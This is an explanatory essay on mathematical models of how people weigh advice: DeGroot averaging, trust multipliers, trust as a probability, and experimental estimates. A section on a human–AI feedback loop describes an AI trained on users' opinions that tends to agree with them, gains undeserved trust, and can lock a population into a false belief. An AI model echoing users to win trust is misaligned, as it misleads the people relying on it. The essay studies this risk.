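In the simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 and which is named after him, everybody starts with an opinion, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of everybody's latest opinions, including their own. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, puts the weights in a table with one row per person, and each row adds up to 1. If a judge has one advisor and a weight of advice of 0.39, the judge's row has 0.61 for their own opinion and 0.39 for the advisor's, so the trust parameter is the same number as the weight of advice.

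When there are several advisors, they have to share the weight given to advice, because the weights in a row must sum to 1. The students in Yaniv and Milyavsky's study gave two opinions about as much combined influence as eight. A modeller who wants eight advisors to have a total weight of 0.4 should therefore give each of them 0.05. If each had a weight of 0.39, the row would sum to more than 3.

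People in DeGroot's model keep averaging, whereas judges in experiments usually revise once. Suppose a judge at 150 coins and an advisor at 163 each give the other a weight of 0.3. After one exchange they are at 153.9 and 159.1, and each further exchange shrinks the gap to 40 per cent of its previous size. After three exchanges they are less than one coin apart, on either side of the midpoint. If the two are equally accurate, the midpoint is the best answer, so discounting each other equally only delays their reaching it.

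When two people discount each other unequally, the one who moves less has more influence on where they end up:

judge's share of the final opinion = weight the advisor gives the judge / (that weight + weight the judge gives the advisor)

In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, the better-informed students gave advice a mean weight of 0.20 and the others gave it 0.33. If one student of each kind kept exchanging estimates and using these weights, they would converge on an estimate in which the better-informed student's initial answer had a weight of 0.33/0.53 = 0.62. Their average errors of 46 and 66 years justify a weight of 0.67, if the errors are independent. The two would therefore end up close to the best combination, even though both discount advice heavily. Yaniv's students saw a stranger's answer only once, however, so they might not keep using the same weights.

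The same principle holds for larger groups. Golub describes a result that a growing group will reach the truth by averaging only if no single member's share of the final opinion stays sizeable. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, use DeGroot's model to separate the effect on the group from the effect on its members:

change in members' average squared error = change in squared error of the group's mean + change in the variance of opinions

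If a jar holds 150 coins and a judge guesses 140 while an advisor guesses 180, their average squared error is 500. If both move 30 per cent of the way towards the other's guess, their mean stays at 160 and the average squared error falls to 164. If only the judge moves, by 60 per cent, the mean rises to 172 and the average squared error rises to 548. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published experiments with 2,236 group trials and found that opinions became more similar in 90 per cent of the trials. Members usually became more accurate, even when the group's mean got worse.

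### Trust as a multiplier

A trust multiplier, λ, scales the advisor's precision before the judge combines the two estimates. In the Bayesian formula for the weight, λτA takes the place of τA:

weight of advice = λτA / (τJ + λτA)

A multiplier of 0 means that the judge ignores the advice, and 1 means that the judge takes the advisor's precision at face value. Between 0 and 1, the judge treats the advice as noisier than it is. Solving for the multiplier gives:

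λ = weight / (1 − weight) × τJ / τA

If judge and advisor are equally precise, the pooled mean weight of 0.39 implies a multiplier of 0.64. A higher weight can go with a lower multiplier. Bailey and colleagues' high-quality advisors received a mean weight of 0.48, but if they were four times as precise as the judges, the multiplier was 0.23.

A multiplier also lets the weight on advice change with the precision of the judge and the advisor. If a judge with a multiplier of 0.64 gets a much better photograph of the jar and becomes four times as precise, the weight falls from 0.39 to 0.14. If the advisor becomes four times as precise instead, it rises to 0.72. In DeGroot's model, the weight is fixed and would stay at 0.39 in both cases.

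Experiments in which researchers can calculate the best weight allow a test of whether one multiplier is enough. For independent errors, the best weight depends only on the two precisions, so:

λ = [weight / (1 − weight)] / [best weight / (1 − best weight)]

| Experiment | Judge or advisor | Mean weight | Best weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaniv, historical dates | Better-informed judges | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
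| Yaniv, historical dates | Less-informed judges | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Zonca and colleagues, moving dots | Advisor equal to the judge | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Zonca and colleagues, moving dots | More accurate advisor | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Love and colleagues, coloured display | Inaccurate bot | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| Love and colleagues, coloured display | Accurate bot | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

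The two halves of Yaniv's class have the same multiplier, as the formula predicts if everyone distrusts the advice equally. This is a single comparison with 30 students, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed weight.

The multiplier falls as the advisor gets better, from 0.52 to 0.32 in one experiment and from 1.15 to 0.07 in the other. The 0.07 is probably too low, because truncation pulls high weights down and the multiplier is very sensitive to small changes when the best weight is near 1. By these figures, when an advisor is four times as precise, judges respond as if the advisor were only about one and a half times as precise. A modeller who estimates the multiplier with one advisor and applies it to a much better one will therefore predict too much advice taking.

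### A loop between people and an AI

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use trust multipliers to model people who learn from an AI that has in turn learned from them. Their concern is that the whole population could settle permanently on a false belief. Each agent, human or AI, tries to estimate the same quantity and makes one noisy observation of it in every round. From these observations alone, the agent has a private estimate, whose precision rises steadily. The agent then adds what the others reported in the previous round:

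combined precision = private precision + sum of (trust × the other agent's combined precision)

The combined estimate is the average of the private estimate and the other agents' reports, each weighted by its term in this sum. The trust numbers form the trust matrix, whose rows need not add up to 1 because its entries multiply precisions and are not weights. Qiu and colleagues describe a trust of 1 as treating another agent's belief as no more or less trustworthy than one's own. This trust gives a weight of 0.5 only if the two precisions are equal.

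In the main example, one AI talks to many people, who don't talk to one another. The AI's trust in each person, λ1, represents how strongly it learns from human preferences, and λ2 is each person's trust in the AI. The table shows what the formula gives for each person when there are 100 people, both trust parameters are 0.1, and every observation has a precision of 1.

| Round | AI's last reported precision | Person's private precision | Weight on the AI's estimate |
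|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 46 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 | 0.53 |

Trust stays at 0.1 while the weight rises from 0.05 to over 0.5, because the AI pools a hundred people's observations and reports more precision each time. Someone measuring the weight of advice would conclude in round 2 that people hardly listen to the AI, and in round 6 that they listen more than judges in most experiments do.

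People in the model treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even when it is partly based on theirs. Suppose a judge and an AI have equally good evidence about the number of coins in a jar, and the judge's evidence points to 150 and the AI's to 170. The AI learns the judge's estimate and reports 160, with twice the precision of either source. The judge treats this report as independent and settles on (150 + 2 × 160) / 3 = 156.7, which counts the judge's evidence twice and the AI's once. The judge should have adopted 160, a weight of 1 on the advice, but the actual weight is 0.67. A researcher could easily read 0.67 as strong trust in the AI, when the judge has put too much weight on their own evidence.

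The judge is also too confident, believing the new estimate is three times as precise as the original when it can only be twice as precise. If the AI learns from the judge again, it returns to 160 but reports four times the original precision, although nobody has looked at the jar again. A multiplier of 0.5 would give the judge the right confidence, but the estimate would be 155, further from 160.

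Low trust keeps this growth in check, since each trip round the loop then adds less than the one before. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the outcome depends on whether the following product is above 1:

number of people × λ1 × λ2

Below 1, every agent's estimate converges to the truth. Above 1, reported precision grows exponentially while real observations arrive at a constant rate, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing and early errors become permanent. In 15 simulated runs with a product of 0.9, the group approached the truth. With a product of 1.0 it still did, but was overconfident, and with 1.1 every run ended at a false value. (The theorem as printed is about the private estimates, but these always reach the truth in the end. It makes sense only for the combined estimates.)

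Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people it takes only a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction. Translated into a weight of advice, it looks more demanding. Suppose that people are equally precise and the AI has no evidence of its own, only the pooled opinions of its users. The precision of the pool is then the number of people times λ1, relative to one person's, and people multiply this by λ2. On their first exchange with the AI, they therefore give it this weight:

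weight on the AI = product / (1 + product)

A product of 1 corresponds to a weight of 0.5, so the condition for lock-in is that people would give more than half the weight to a first summary of their own opinions. The pooled mean weight of 0.39 corresponds to a product of 0.64, and the weight of 0.48 for high-quality advisors corresponds to 0.92, both below the threshold. Doctors gave a cancer-risk calculator a weight of 0.54, which corresponds to a product of 1.17, above the threshold. But the calculator's makers used patient records, not doctors' opinions, so there was no feedback loop.

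Whether people fall above or below the threshold can also depend on how researchers calculate the weight. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants gave the city's AI system a mean weight of 0.38, for a product of 0.61, but the slope for the same system was 0.65, for a product of 1.86. The AI had not learned from the participants, so neither figure establishes whether a real population would lock in.

The number of users matters less than the formula implies if trust per person falls as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The experiments with two to eight advisors also suggest that trust per person falls. If the weight on a summary levels off below a half however many people it covers, the product stays below 1.

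Discounting avoids lock-in, but it also wastes good information when a judge gives less than half the weight to the average of 100 independent and equally accurate estimates, which deserves nearly all of it in a single exchange. Discounting is useful here only because people don't correct for the double counting. If they could subtract what the AI had already learned from them, as the analysts in the sales-forecast example do with their shared forecast, they could trust it fully.

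Qiu and colleagues' other evidence doesn't provide a value for trust. In one simulation, 100 agents played by a language model consulted an authority that had access to the group's beliefs, and the group ended up close to one extreme on all four topics. But they set trust with phrases such as "high trust", which have no known conversion into a multiplier. They also analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. This analysis tracked what people wrote about and didn't measure how far the AI's answers moved them.

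### Trust as a probability

Trust can also be the probability that the advisor is reliable. Suppose that reliable advice and the judge's own estimate both have a typical error of 10 coins, while unreliable advice could be anywhere in a range of 200 coins. After seeing the advice, the judge first updates the probability that it is reliable:

updated trust = trust × R / [trust × R + (1 − trust) / 200]

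R is how likely reliable advice is to land at that distance from the judge's estimate, calculated from a normal curve with a variance of 100 + 100. Reliable advice should get a weight of 0.5, so the weight of advice is half the updated trust. The table assumes an initial trust of 0.8.

| Advice distance, in coins | Updated trust | Weight of advice | Shift, in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
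| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| 60 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | 0.1 |

A trust of 0.8 can therefore produce almost any weight between 0 and 0.48. But if the judge's beliefs about the advisor are right, the updated trust averages 0.8 over many pieces of advice, so the mean weight is 0.40.

The judge in the table moves less for advice 40 coins away than for advice 30 coins away. Yaniv's better-informed students behaved somewhat like this, but Schultze and colleagues found that people gave the nearest advice the least weight and that their shifts kept growing with distance. The judge's slope would be about 0.10 when the mean weight is 0.40, because the slope depends mostly on distant advice, which this judge nearly ignores. But in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, all three slopes were higher than the means. A probability of reliability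 poorly describes how people treat ordinary figures, though it may describe how they treat absurd ones.

The next table shows the weight on advice after one thing changes. Each parameter is set to the value that gives a mean weight of 0.39 when judge and advisor are equally precise.

| What changes | Fixed weight, 0.39 | Multiplier, 0.64 | Probability, 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge becomes four times as precise | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
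| Advisor becomes four times as precise | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Advice is 60 coins away | 0.39 | 0.39 | less than 0.01 |

The evidence for the first row favours the multiplier or the probability, because people who know more take less advice, by roughly the right amount. In the second row, judges fall between the fixed weight and the other two, because they raise the weight for a better advisor, but by too little. No parameter gets the effect of distance right, though a constant weight is a fair approximation except at the shortest distances.

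### How trust changes

The probability model also implies how trust should change with experience. If the judge's trust in the advisor starts at 0.8, advice 5 coins away raises it to 0.95, a gain of 0.15, and advice 40 coins away lowers it to 0.29, a loss of 0.51. Yaniv and Kleinberger found this kind of asymmetry in people, who formed opinions of an advisor quickly and took away a good reputation more readily than they gave one.

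That need not be a bias. Trust that starts at 0.8 has more room to fall than to rise. If trust starts at 0.2, the same two pieces of advice raise it to 0.57 or lower it to 0.03, so it can rise more than it can fall. Judges are irrational only if a distrusted advisor also loses trust more easily than it gains it. In Love and colleagues' study, participants' weights only partly recovered after the bot became accurate again. This is evidence of slow forgiveness, although the participants had good reason to fear another bad phase.

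The judge in this example never learns the right answer and adjusts trust using only the distance between the two estimates. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) tested whether people can do this. In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence. One of four virtual advisors then named a box, sounding either sure or unsure, and participants could change their answer and confidence. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 per cent of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback.

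Both groups learned to prefer advisors who were more accurate and whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. Without feedback, a participant can still notice how often an advisor agrees. With two possible answers and independent errors:

agreement rate = judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy + (1 − judge's accuracy) × (1 − advisor's accuracy)

A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time on 62 per cent of questions, and with one who is right 60 per cent of the time on 54 per cent. The advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement, so the judge is slow to learn which is better. Learning is faster if they pay most attention to answers they feel sure about. Where the judge is 95 per cent likely to be right, the two agreement rates are 77 and 59 per cent. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a model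 that weights agreement by confidence could explain the main patterns in their data.

This method fails when judge and advisor make the same mistakes. An advisor who copies the judge always agrees and so looks perfect, but adds nothing. In two further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made advisors' answers depend on the participants', and people without feedback misjudged the advisors as agreement-based learning predicts. An AI trained on its users' opinions would be this kind of advisor. Because it would tend to agree with them, it might earn more trust than it deserves and so raise the product in Qiu and colleagues' model. Their model leaves out this effect because it does not make trust depend on agreement.

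Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that changes over time and differs between people. The group still locks in if the sum of the products λ1 × λ2 over all users stays above some number greater than 1, and if trust changes slowly enough from round to round. The result does not cover a population whose trust falls far enough after a visible failure to bring the sum below 1, and then recovers. Love and colleagues' participants did roughly that, though the bot in that study never learned from them.

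A group can still find the truth when its members' trust in one another changes. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, study people who combine their neighbours' latest beliefs with new evidence of their own and may change how they do so as others gain or lose credibility. The paper proves that everyone eventually believes the truth, provided that the network links everybody, directly or through others, and that the rules for combining beliefs meet certain conditions. The people in the model also double count evidence, because they treat a neighbour's current belief as if it summed up everything the neighbour has learned.

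They probably escape lock-in because their rules amount to weights that add up to 1. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, such weights keep the loop at the threshold, never above it. The multipliers in a trust matrix have no such limit, so a modeller who enters weights from experiments as multipliers could create a lock-in that the data don't support.

The weight on advice can also change with the advisor's own confidence. In *Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026), one person's influence on another is a fixed network weight multiplied by the sender's confidence at that moment. A neighbour with a network weight of 0.5 has an influence of 0.3 when 60 per cent confident and 0.45 when 90 per cent confident. In the paper's simulations, people learned by trial and error which of two options paid better. Moderate social influence helped groups correct early mistakes, but strong influence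 sometimes made a whole group settle on the worse option, because confident errors spread.

People choose between options in this model, so its influence parameter can't be converted into a weight of advice. The idea of multiplying by confidence can still be compared with Zonca and colleagues' data. Their participants gave an equally accurate advisor a weight of 0.37, and average confidence was 69 per cent. If the weight were proportional to confidence, it would rise by 0.11, to 0.48, on a trial where the advisor was 20 points more confident. The actual rise was 0.10, but other rules would fit this single result as well.

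### Rated trust and the weight

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust the advice. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur*, had students estimate how many coins were in a glass in each of six photographs, gave them advice, and measured their confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice. The trust questionnaire had five items, such as whether the advice was high quality and how many of the six pieces of advice were close to the truth. Scores ran from 0 to 6. The table shows mean weights and ratings.

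| Study and condition | People | Weight of advice | Confidence in own estimates | Trust in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, advisor not described | 50 | 0.24 | 3.43 | 2.22 |
| 2, clear photographs | 45 | 0.36 | 3.52 | 3.37 |
| 2, blurred photographs | 49 | 0.45 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| 3, novice advisor | 53 | 0.20 | 3.01 | 1.75 |
| 3, expert advisor | 51 | 0.51 | 3.22 | 3.88 |

In the first study, confidence and trust together accounted for 51 per cent of the differences between people's weights on advice. The weight was 0.08 higher for each extra point of trust and 0.07 lower for each extra point of confidence. In the second study, blurring the photographs lowered people's confidence and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45, while trust in the advice hardly changed. This is further evidence against a fixed weight. The multiplier formula gives the same increase if people think their own estimates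 have become 31 per cent less precise.

Rated trust doesn't account for the whole effect of expertise. The expert's trust rating was 2.13 points higher than the novice's. At 0.08 per point, also the figure in the second study, that difference would raise the weight on advice by 0.17, but the weight rose by 0.31. Two people may also use the 0 to 6 scale differently, and no rating on it corresponds to a multiplier of 1, because raters are never asked to compare the adviser's accuracy with their own.

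The order of the questions is another problem, because Wang and Du's participants rated the advice after deciding how far to follow it. Someone who has just moved halfway towards a figure has a reason to call it accurate, so the weight may have influenced the rating as well as the other way round.

A 2025 series of experiments, *Trust is a two way street*, shows how far ratings and weights can diverge. The researchers tested whether people take more advice from an advisor who trusts them. The advisor first received 10 points, which a lottery could turn into money, and could send all or only one of them to the judge. The researchers tripled whatever the advisor sent, and the judge could later return some. The judge then estimated the average of 100 hidden numbers after seeing five of them. The advisor had seen 20, which justified a weight of 0.83 on the advice.

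In the study with this design, which had 200 participants, those with a trusting advisor gave the advice a weight of about 0.72. The researchers' regression implies a weight of about 0.57 for the others. These weights correspond to multipliers of 0.53 and 0.27, so the judge's apparent trust in the advisor's precision roughly doubled when the advisor sent 10 points instead of one.

The judges rated the two advisors' accuracy similarly, though. They thought the trusting advisor had been accurate in 5.03 of the eight rounds and the distrusting one in 4.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had given the distrusting advisor less weight because they believed that advisor was half as precise, then, assuming normally distributed errors, they should have estimated about 3.8 accurate rounds.

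Later studies in the series did find a difference in ratings. In the second, with 404 people, judges with well-informed advisors thought the trusting ones had been accurate in 5.74 rounds and the distrusting ones in 3.92. But the advisor's earlier generosity still predicted the weight judges gave the advice after the researchers controlled for these ratings, so perceived accuracy was only part of the reason. Judges also rated the advisors at the end, and may have adjusted their ratings to fit how they had used the advice.

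The remaining effect may come from a wish to return the favour. In a scenario study with 202 employed people, the colleague's perceived competence and the participants' motivation to reciprocate both helped explain why participants were more willing to follow a colleague who had trusted them. Another experiment, with 609 people, suggests that gratitude isn't the only motive, because judges also took more advice from someone they had only seen trusting a third person. When one person had trusted them and a different person gave the advice, the effect was small and not significant.

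A multiplier estimated from weights will also reflect motives other than accuracy, such as politeness. In the 404-person study, some advisors had seen only five numbers and the judges ten, so the advice deserved a weight of 0.31. Judges gave the distrusting advisors about that much weight, a multiplier of roughly 1, and gave the trusting ones significantly more. Some judges were probably being polite to an advisor who had been generous, which made their estimates less accurate. Taken literally, though, a multiplier above 1 would mean that they overestimated how good a guide five numbers are.
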